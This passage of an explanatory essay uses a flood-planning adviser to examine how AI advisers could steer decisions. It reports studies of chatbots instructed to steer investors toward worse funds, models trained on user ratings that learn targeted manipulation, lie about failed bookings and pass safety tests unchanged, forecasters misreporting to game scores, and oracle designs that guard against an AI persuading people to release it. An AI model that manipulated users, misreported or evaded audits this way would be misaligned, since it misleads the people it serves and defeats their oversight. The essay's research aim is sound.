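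A partial remedy is to add plans the adviser did not pick. Suppose a separate program draws one plan at random, with every percentage of wall from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the adviser then adds its own proposal. The most wall the adviser can get accepted falls from 70 percent to an average of 61. With four random plans, the average is 50. This calculation assumes that plans differ only in how much wall they contain. Most plans drawn from several hundred thousand real candidates would probably be poor in other ways, so the committee would need many more draws to get the same protection.

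Romer and Rosenthal also assumed that the agenda setter knows exactly what voters want, that everybody votes, and that there is only one vote. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), covers uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. In the original model, the rules let only the agenda setter make proposals. The flood committee has more freedom than those voters, because it can reject the list and ask for a plan with about 40 percent wall. But it may not know that a good plan with 40 percent wall exists, and if it believes that 70 percent is the least that would work, it has no reason to ask.

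### Choosing the evidence

The adviser can also steer a decision about a single plan by choosing how to test it. The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In the model, a sender designs a source of evidence, and a receiver who knows the design sees the result and then acts.

Suppose a barrier design has a 30 percent chance of being sound, and the committee will approve it only if it thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. Without further evidence, the committee will reject the design. The adviser is trying to get the design approved whether or not it is sound, and proposes to simulate one storm drawn at random from a set of seven. A sound barrier withstands all seven storms, and an unsound one withstands three.

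Out of 100 such designs, all 30 sound ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A committee that sees a pass correctly concludes that the design has an even chance of being sound, and it approves. The adviser wins approval 60 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if the test exposed every unsound design. This happens even though the adviser reports every result truthfully and the committee knows how many of the storms an unsound barrier would survive.

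The fraction 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Let q be the chance that an unsound design passes. After a pass, the probability that the design is sound is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

The chance of a pass is the denominator, 0.3 + 0.7q. The adviser wants this to be as large as possible, but the committee approves only if the whole expression is at least 0.5. The largest denominator that meets this condition is 0.6, which gives 0.7q = 0.3 and q = 3/7. No other test can do better, because at least half of the designs the committee approves must be sound, so the 30 sound designs in every 100 allow at most 30 unsound ones to be approved.

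A threshold of 50 percent means that approving an unsound design harms the committee as much as approving a sound one benefits it. The 30 good approvals and 30 bad ones cancel out, so the committee again does no better than if it had refused everything. A stricter committee that insisted on 75 percent would get better evidence, because the adviser could win approval at most 40 percent of the time and would have to offer a test that only one unsound design in seven passes. But the committee would have to keep to this rule even when a design had, say, a 60 percent chance of being sound and approving it looked worthwhile.

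An independent check helps less if the adviser knows about it. Suppose the city's engineers catch half of all unsound designs and never object to a sound one. The adviser can respond by making its test easier, so that 60 of the 70 unsound designs pass. The engineers stop 30 of these, and the committee still approves 60 designs, half of them unsound. If the adviser did not expect the check and kept its original test, the engineers would stop 15 of the 30 unsound designs that passed, and two-thirds of the approved designs would be sound. A check that catches more than four-sevenths of unsound designs helps even when the adviser expects it, because fewer than 30 unsound designs would be approved even if the adviser's test let every design through.

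The 60 percent limit depends on a committee that reasons perfectly and an adviser that must report whatever the test finds. If the adviser could secretly repeat the simulation until the barrier survived, and the committee thought it had been run only once, the committee would approve every design. If the committee knew that the adviser could report anything it liked, it would ignore the report and reject every design. Real committees may well not know how many of the seven storms an unsound barrier would survive, so an adviser could mislead them more than is possible in the model.

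### Does a second adviser help?

The value of a second adviser depends on what it prefers. If both advisers want as much wall as possible and don't care whose plan wins, neither gains by proposing less wall than the other, so both can propose 70 percent. This is a likely result of asking two copies of the same model. If the second adviser wants as little wall as possible, each has to move closer to 40 percent to beat the other, until both propose 40 percent. Romer and Rosenthal drew the same contrast between an agenda setter with no rivals and a two-candidate election, which in the standard theory leads to the median voter's favorite policy.

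A second adviser can be less useful when the advice is an estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant. The client averages their own estimate with any advice they receive, giving more weight to sources they trust more. The adviser knows these weights and can predict the assistant's answer, perhaps by asking it the same question, but does not know whether the client will consult it.

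Suppose a councillor thinks the sea will rise by 40 centimetres over fifty years, and the assistant would also say 40. The adviser wants the councillor to believe 70, and the councillor gives every source equal weight. If the councillor never consults the assistant, the adviser can say 100, since the average of 40 and 100 is 70. If the councillor always consults it, the adviser can say 130 instead, since the average of 40, 40 and 130 is also 70. The second opinion doesn't change what the councillor ends up believing, because the adviser has allowed for it in advance.

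Uncertainty about whether the councillor will ask does make the adviser's task harder. Let p be the chance of consultation, and t the assistant's weight divided by the combined weight of the adviser and the councillor's own estimate. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the best the adviser can do is an average squared miss of

p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

times the squared gap between its target and the assistant's answer. Here t is 1/2 and the gap is 30. If p is also 1/2, the result is about 35, a typical miss of 6 centimetres. The adviser says 109, and the councillor ends up believing 75 without the assistant and 63 with it. The average is still 69, so the adviser has lost precision but the councillor is hardly any closer to 40. The miss is zero when p is 0 or 1 and, in this example, largest when p is 0.6. An assistant whose answers the adviser cannot fully predict adds to it.

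Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the client takes the recommendation at face value, however high it is. If a councillor dismissed any figure above 100, the adviser could not usefully recommend more than that, and consulting the assistant would then bring the final estimate down to 60. The second opinion helps here because the adviser cannot exaggerate enough to cancel it. The model also applies to a well-meaning adviser who wants the final estimate to be accurate and is correcting an assistant's mistake.

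Liu and Sinchaisri tested that benign case with 69 people who played a city-management game for a university course assignment. Players forecast figures such as the number of applications for a municipal grant, then revised their forecasts after seeing prewritten advice labelled as coming from an official AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When both AI recommendations appeared, players gave their own estimate a weight of 0.35 in the final forecast, the official system 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28. Official advice designed to cancel the personal AI's error reduced the average final error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference could have been due to chance.

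The game also suggests how easily people give up on a second opinion. In some rounds, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51 percent of rounds with a four-character code and 25 percent with a ten-character code, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 players never saw it in these rounds. The rounds came in a fixed order, so code length may not explain the whole decline.

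### How strongly AI steers people in experiments

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested steering where one option was strictly worse than the other. In each of six periods, each investor had 100 units of play money that could be converted into real pay. Investors first fixed an amount x to put into an index fund every period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and took 3 percent.

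However the index performs, the final values are proportional to 0.91(x − 2) for A and 0.97(x − 6) for B, where x is the amount invested. A is better for investments of up to 66 units, and B is better for larger ones. Few people would see this at a glance. Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the better fund.

Other investors had to send at least one message to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The experimenters randomly assigned the chatbot a fund to promote and instructed it to "subtly steer" undecided investors toward that fund in no more than three short sentences. In one version, they told investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice. In separate groups, human advisers earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote.

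| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The disclosure made no measurable difference. Investors knew that the bank had an interest but not which fund paid the bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct. But if they had assumed that the bank's chatbot would recommend whichever fund paid, they would have learned nothing from its recommendation about which fund was better. They followed it anyway, unlike the sceptical committee in the persuasion model. The results for financial advisers are less certain because that group had only 200 investors. When promoting the worse fund, the advisers did not differ significantly from the chatbots.

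Competence gave investors little protection. Among those who had put in at least 67 units, 88 percent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48 percent did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Both funds were visible throughout, so the chatbot could steer investors without hiding options, just by explaining a comparison they found hard to make themselves.

People can also be persuaded on subjects where they already have opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them.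 Compared with an unrelated chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

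A short option table leaves less room for this kind of persuasion than a long conversation does. But the fund chatbot moved choices by almost 30 points with replies of three sentences or fewer, so brevity isn't enough to prevent steering when readers cannot check the comparison. The investors probably also had weaker prior views about fee structures than Hackenburg's participants had about politics.

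In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less when a decision is hard to reverse, since a city that was persuaded to sign a contract for a barrier still has to pay for it after the effect fades.

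### Instructed persuasion and ordinary advice

Both sets of experiments measured how well an AI pursues an aim that somebody has given it. A supplier with an interest in the decision, such as a company that builds barriers, could put the same kind of instruction into a flood adviser, and the committee would never see it. The results also show what an adviser with a preference of its own could do, if it were as capable as these models and used its abilities in the same way. The experiments did not measure how often an adviser without such instructions steers people.

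The limited evidence on ordinary advice is mixed. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99 percent of 1,000 tests, so the harmful recommendations came from the instruction rather than a calculation error. However, the chatbot had an assigned fund in every conversation with investors, so the experiment did not measure how people would respond to its unprompted advice. In politics, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which everyday conversations with chatbots shifted people's views, including one paper on chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade. Such a shift could come from the information in the answers or from a lean in the model, and neither requires the model to be trying to persuade.

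The same persuasiveness makes good advice useful. The neutral chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 24 percentage points when it promoted that fund. Among those who had invested 66 units or less, 28 percent chose the better fund without a chatbot, and 74 to 86 percent chose it when a chatbot promoted it. Investors who ignored every recommendation would have avoided the bad advice but missed these gains.

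## Can an adviser be built that has no stake in how its advice is received?

The fund chatbot steered investors because the experimenters had told it to. An adviser could also acquire a preference that nobody intended, if its training rewards something that depends on how readers react. Two obvious kinds of feedback are an approval reward, which scores advice by how highly people rate it, and an accuracy reward, which scores predictions by whether they come true. Approval is much quicker to collect. The flood committee can rate a report on the day it arrives, but checking the forecast may take decades.

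### What approval rewards teach

Chatbots often agree with users or flatter them at the expense of a good answer, which researchers call sycophancy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2022 and 2023 in which language models tended to confirm users' beliefs, with some evidence that training on human ratings contributed. It is unclear how much sycophancy comes from the ratings and how much from the human writing that models learn from first. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on ratings can lead a model to persuade its human raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right.

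Williams and colleagues tested how much further the habit can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the chatbot replied to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies. They then trained the chatbot to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, continuing until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

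| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a habit the user wants to keep | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
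| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. Models from the Gemma-2 family also learned them, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In a further experiment, only 2 percent of the therapy users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their profiles and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The profiles hinted that the 2 percent were gullible or dependent, but the result did not rely on that particular hint. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2 percent of users were at risk. An adviser that served hundreds of cities could therefore pass an audit of typical cases while misleading the few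 councils that reward flattery.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data, even as three-quarters of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to nudge users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because when it reasoned in writing before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

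The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the risky-action setting was unrealistic, because its users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful action. The experiments show what a chatbot can learn from people who rate it this way, but not how common such people are. Paid raters are harder to target because the chatbot usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, but a flood committee that rates its own adviser lacks that protection. Adam Oberman's model suggests that, over many rounds of advice, approval can also reward an adviser for making people depend on it.

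### Why accuracy rewards also create a stake

An adviser rewarded for accuracy rather than for pleasing its controllers can still have a stake in how its advice is received. The controllers' choice determines which predictions anybody can check, so the adviser can improve its record by influencing that choice.

Suppose option A would succeed with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.05. The committee picks whichever option the adviser rates higher. The developer can score only the prediction for that option, because nobody finds out how the other would have gone. The score is the squared error, meaning the squared gap between the reported probability and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. If the true probability is p and the adviser reports r, its expected loss is

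p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The last term is zero when the adviser reports honestly, so honesty gives it the best expected score for any single option. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. The remaining term, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the option is, and honesty can't reduce it. It is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for A and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for B.

If an adviser reports A's chance of success as 4 percent and B's as its true 5 percent, the committee picks B. This lowers the adviser's expected loss from 0.16 to 0.0475, and the false figure for A adds nothing to that loss because nobody tests it. The city's chance of success drops from 80 percent to 5 percent. The score favours predictable options, which can also be good ones. An option with a 97 percent chance of success would have an expected loss of about 0.03, lower than that of A or B.

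Other scoring rules share this fault with squared error. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scores fail when the controller will make only one decision and observe only its outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows the same incentive with a logarithmic score. It also draws on a result by Othman and Sandholm implying that, if a controller always picks the most attractive option, no scoring rule that treats all options alike can guarantee honest reports.

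How strongly this incentive acts in practice depends on the training method. In ordinary supervised learning, each result moves the prediction for the chosen option closer to what happened, and the adviser is not rewarded for steering people toward an option that is easy to predict. Even then, an accidental report of 0.04 for A would persist, because nobody would pick A and discover the mistake. Reinforcement learning on the final score is more dangerous because it strengthens whatever reports led to a low loss, including the false one. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the one with the best track record also selects for reports that lead to a low loss, even if they are false.

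### Repairs and what they cost

The committee could choose partly at random. In a 2011 model by Chen and Kash, the decision-maker announces in advance how the expert's report will determine the probability of choosing each option. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a suitable score, which is an ordinary proper score divided by the probability of the chosen option.

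Suppose the committee takes the higher-rated option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Dividing the adviser's loss on the chosen option by the probability of that choice cancels out how often each option is chosen, so the adviser's expected loss is the sum of its expected losses on both options, whichever it ranks first. An honest adviser expects to lose 0.16 + 0.0475 = 0.2075. If it reports A at 0.04, its expected loss on A rises to about 0.738 and the total to about 0.785, so lying no longer reduces its expected loss.

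In return, the committee has to take the worse option one time in ten, which cuts its chance of success from 80 to 72.5 percent. It could make the random picks rarer, but if they happen one time in a hundred, the score multiplies the loss on each of them by 100, and luck mostly determines the results unless there are a great many decisions. The committee must also go through with every draw, because an adviser that expected it to back out could misreport safely. Every option needs some chance of selection, even plans left off the list, because otherwise the adviser could avoid a loss on an unpredictable plan by not showing it. Random choice could work for a website that tests page layouts thousands of times a day, but no city will decide at random whether to build a flood barrier.

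*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a fix that doesn't use lotteries: several advisers compete, and each gains only what the others lose. Suppose two advisers both know the true probabilities, and each one's score is its rival's loss minus its own. The committee considers the more favourable prediction for each option. If one adviser reports A at 0.04 while the other honestly reports 0.8, the committee still picks A, and the dishonest adviser's loss exceeds its rival's by (0.8 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.58. If both report 0.04, either can gain the same amount by switching to the truth. An unpredictable option increases both advisers' losses equally, so neither has a reason to avoid it. This works only if the advisers care only about the score. Two copies of a model that favours barriers could exaggerate together without either losing to the other.

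A third approach is to reward the adviser for results. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (2022) describes work by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which experts earn a reward proportional to what the decision-maker gains from the chosen alternative. An adviser that earns one point if the chosen option succeeds has an expected reward of 0.8 points if the committee chooses A and 0.05 if it chooses B, so it has an incentive to get A chosen. It could still describe A's chance as 99 percent, because exaggerating doesn't change the reward. More seriously, the adviser now has a stake in what happens in the world, so Karnofsky's reassurance that the program has no lasting goal would no longer apply. If the city measures success by insurance claims, advice that makes claims harder to file will also raise the reward.

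Any of these scores would also have to outweigh the adviser's other interests in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts with such interests, and notes that good incentives are especially hard to design when the outcome depends on the decision. An adviser built to win contracts for a barrier company could accept a poor accuracy score to make a sale.

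### Forecasts that make themselves true

An adviser can affect its own accuracy even when it offers no list of options. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine companies whose customers and investors read an oracle's profit forecasts. A company's actual profit is 70 percent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Rewarding the oracle for accuracy therefore favours the inflated forecast.

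Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced. Suppose most residents of the flood city's lowest streets will accept a buy-out only if they expect their neighbours to leave. If the adviser predicts that 90 percent will accept, most may leave, and if it predicts 10 percent, most may stay. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast, so some incidental feature of the adviser would determine which one it gives, and therefore whether the residents leave. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for any system that answers questions in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They add that an oracle trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

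A useful warning can prevent what it predicts. If the adviser predicts that 400 homes will flood next winter, the committee may put up temporary barriers that keep them dry. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves in this way. But an adviser has an incentive to withhold such a warning if its reward depends on the prediction being right after people have read it.

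### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and some message could persuade people to release it. For a question about next winter's floods, the design would work as follows.

1. The committee asks for a number that a machine can check later, such as how many homes will flood.
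2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device decides whether to erase it. The chance of erasure is small, say 1 in 100.
3. If the device erases the answer, no human ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits until the winter is over, counts the flooded homes and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
4. If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. The committee reads the answer only after that.

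The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where o is its answer, F is the true number and S is the scoring rule. I is 1 if the answer was erased before anyone could read it and 0 if it wasn't. The oracle can't affect I, so its best answer is the expected value of F in the case where nobody reads the answer. A persuasive message wouldn't increase the reward, because the reward is always zero when people can read the answer.

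Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on forecasts that people read, because each company then made 30 percent more than the network predicted. Removing the incentive to inflate the figures meant that the network predicted what a company would make if nobody read the forecast, which was not what investors wanted to know. For flood warnings, the counterfactual forecast is the useful one, because the committee wants to know what will happen if it does nothing new.

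The design suits forecasts much better than plans. If the committee asks what it should build and the device erases the answer, nobody builds the suggested plan, so there is no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where an oracle will give useful answers about whether a treatment works only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs. The committee could name a plan in its question, such as the barrier, but it would then have to build the barrier even after an erasure and wait decades for the score. Even when questions can be scored quickly, the oracle gets no feedback on 99 answers in 100.

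Erasure also has to cut off every route from the answer to the result. The automatic scoring system must not be open to manipulation. After an erasure, the committee must not put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer. The first oracle could foresee this, and its best forecast would then describe a city that had read an oracle's answer, so the self-fulfilling effects would return. The design also assumes that the oracle pursues the reward it has been given. If training leaves it with some other goal that happened to earn high scores, the zero reward for answers that people read offers no protection.

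*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so the committee never loses a real answer. Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest asking a system what would happen if its output were immediately deleted. They warn that if this imagined situation contradicts what the system has learned, its probability is zero and the answer becomes zero divided by zero. Any reply would then fit the training, including one that steers the reader.

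### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read the answer but limits what it can be. The committee lists answers it is confident are harmless, and the oracle picks one. In the simplest case, it can answer only yes or no. The oracle might prefer a message that persuades people to release it, but the list doesn't include one.

The reward depends on what happens after the committee acts. For an oracle that picks which of several companies' shares will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it picked. With four companies, the best pick earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Each question must be a separate episode, with no reward from later ones. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

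This design limits the damage an answer can do, but the oracle still has a stake in how people react. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, their buying can make its pick correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle's answer is revealed. They also consider questions with no clear test of success, such as which research project to fund. For these, they propose funding both the oracle's choice and a project chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does.

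The amount of information in an answer also limits how much the oracle can help. Choosing among the city engineers' four plans takes two bits. Choosing one plan from 500,000 takes about 19 bits, and a new plan with drawings and costs takes millions. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss splitting a long answer between two oracles that supply five bits each. If the committee can't check the first half before it asks for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A city could safely use the low-bandwidth design to rank plans it already has. But people want an adviser mainly to find plans they would not have thought of, which this design can't do.

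### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to avoid the problem by training a system that never develops preferences about the world. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop this proposal, called Scientist AI. In the 2025 version, one part of the system generates theories that could explain the data, and another part answers questions by weighing those theories. This second part gives its answers as probabilities and keeps no memory between questions.

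The system learns from fixed data and has no contact with the outside world during training. Bengio and colleagues also expect its preference for simple theories to make hidden goals less likely. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so adding ten bits of secret instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start. They admit that the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

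LawZero has since published a non-technical account and a formal argument. In the first, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting, and aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. In the second, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) blame unintended goals on two current training practices, imitating human text and rewarding answers for their effect on the people who rate them. They give sycophancy as one example and cite 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues on the harm it can do to psychologically vulnerable users.

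The developers would rewrite the training data to prevent imitation. Suppose a builder's brochure claims that tidal barriers never fail. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like it. The Scientist AI's data would record that the brochure made the claim, and the system would treat the claim itself as a separate statement that may be true or false. It would learn to estimate the probability of that statement from all the relevant evidence, including measurements and other people's claims. The flood committee could then get an estimate of how likely a barrier is to fail, rather than what a person would probably write about barriers.

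To remove the stake in outcomes, Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant". Training may correct a prediction that disagrees with what the data support, but it may never favour a version of the system because of what happened after people used its predictions. In the earlier example, the system would get no credit for a low score earned by steering the committee to B. Developers also could not choose between versions by comparing how much error each version made in use. They could, however, add the results of the city's decision to the data for a later system, as ordinary observations.

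Formally, a predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the future events in its questions are relabelled in any way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. One such symmetry swaps heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore can't favour one of two futures that its evidence doesn't distinguish.

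Ordinary program code called a scaffold would put questions to the predictor and decide which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, it would query the predictor for how much releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the predicted increase was above a set limit.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The predictor also supplies the harm estimates for this check, so a dangerous predictor would have to get its harmful answers past its own warnings. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that need many consistent underestimates of danger, or very large ones. They group all possible predictors into bands according to how well they meet the training objective, and show that

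probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but the inequality doesn't establish how small.

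The result depends heavily on whether errors occur independently. Suppose a harmful plan requires twenty underestimates of danger. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance, all twenty will occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. If a single flaw with a one-in-ten chance causes them all, they will occur together once in ten cases. Consequence-invariance removes one likely source of such a flaw, a reward for bringing about particular outcomes. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that a small C is plausible, then assume a small C as a condition of the theorem.

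The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or hazards that the data don't reveal. It applies to a single predictor and leaves open what happens when several interact. It also comes with no finished method for rewriting the data, only a list of what such a method must achieve.

### Objections to prediction without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning, with a classifier, which merely sorts its inputs. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter argued that "non-agentic" may be only a label, because anyone could train a classifier to rate chess moves, and it would become an agent as soon as somebody used its ratings to choose moves. Tallinn made much the same point with his master loop. The 2026 argument partly answers this objection by basing the distinction on training. Two move-raters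 could give identical ratings today even if one was trained on a fixed set of games and the other on how its opponents respond, but only the second could have been rewarded in training for manipulating opponents.

Another objection is that predictions affect the world whatever the training rewards. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor can estimate the effect of releasing each possible answer, like that of any other event. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, as with the buy-out forecasts, the scaffold chooses between them using written rules that people can audit. This moves the choice from the trained network, where nobody can inspect it, into code. Somebody still has to decide whether the rules should favour a forecast that leads residents to leave or one that leads them to stay.

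A network might also contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Researchers call getting a system to report this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that his system may leave out knowledge but claims that it won't lie. The 2026 design makes the system state intermediate claims in ordinary language and give a probability for each, and the training penalises inconsistent claims. Bengio and colleagues concede that this captures only knowledge a system can put into words. A goal-directed process hidden in the network could still produce coherent explanations while distorting the estimates that matter for safety. They reply that the distortions would have to form a coordinated pattern of the kind their theorem makes improbable, so this defence also relies on a small C.

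Testing may not show whether an adviser has a stake in how its advice is received, because a system might behave differently when it can tell that it is in training. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and asked them which sentence the disturbance had affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a common training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, so a model might in principle recognise training by detecting dropout. The experiment did not show any model using this ability to deceive.

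The most important objection for an adviser comes from Bengio and colleagues, who warned in 2025 that asking their system for plans of action could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, even without a reward. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the current design, in which the scaffold receives the goal, develops the plan and proposes the actions, while the Scientist AI predicts the risks. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he could have communicated this better. He had emphasised safe oracles when the world wanted agents, and he now sees the Scientist AI's first use as a check on agents that companies already have.

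A flood adviser built this way would closely resemble Karnofsky's pseudocode, with the Scientist AI as `prediction_function` and the scaffold as the loop around it. The predictor might have no stake in which plan is chosen, but a wide search would still favour plans whose dangers the predictor had underestimated by chance. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such errors.

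## Do people defer more as an adviser proves reliable?

An adviser with no stake in a decision can still be wrong, so the flood committee has reason to check the adviser's plans regardless of how the developer trained it. But checks cost money, and each correct answer makes the next check seem less worthwhile, so the committee defers more, and some of that deference is sensible.

### When a check stops paying for itself

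Suppose the city also asks the adviser routine questions, such as when to service a pump, and always finds out later whether the answer was right. Let e be the adviser's error rate. At the start, the committee knows nothing about e and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. An adviser with error rate e gets n answers in a row right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. After such a run, Bayes' rule weights each possible e by that probability, and the weighted average is

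∫ e(1 − e)ⁿ de ÷ ∫ (1 − e)ⁿ de = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs the city 10,000, and an engineer can check an answer for 25 but catches only half the errors. On average, a check saves ½ × 10,000 × 1/(n + 2), or 5,000/(n + 2).

| Correct answers so far, with no errors | Expected error rate | Average saving from one check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2,500 |
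| 8 | 10% | 500 |
| 48 | 2% | 100 |
| 98 | 1% | 50 |
| 198 | 0.5% | 25 |
| 998 | 0.1% | 5 |

After 198 correct answers, a check saves exactly what it costs. From then on, checking every answer would cost the city more than it saved, so even a diligent and skeptical committee would be right to stop.

The threshold is higher if the city doesn't hear about every mistake. Suppose its only information comes from the engineer, who misses half the errors. The probability of n clean checks is then (1 − e/2)ⁿ, the expected error rate after them is about 2/(n + 2), and checking is worthwhile until about 398 answers have passed the check. If the engineer stops checking and mistakes take years to show, the committee learns nothing more about the adviser, although its members may feel that the good record is still growing.

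### Why a good record may not carry over

Even with full feedback, 198 correct answers leave about a 14 percent chance that the true error rate is above 1 in 100. A bigger weakness is that the record covers only the questions the city asked. Suppose 197 of them concerned ordinary weather and one concerned a storm surge that arrived while the river was already high. If the committee treats the two kinds of question separately, it should expect an error rate of 1/3 on the rare kind after a single success. Checking the next such question would save about 1,667, nearly 67 times the cost of the check, but a committee that lumps all 198 answers together would skip it. Complete separation is too pessimistic, since an adviser that handles ordinary weather well probably has some skill with surges too, but the committee can't tell how much from the routine answers.

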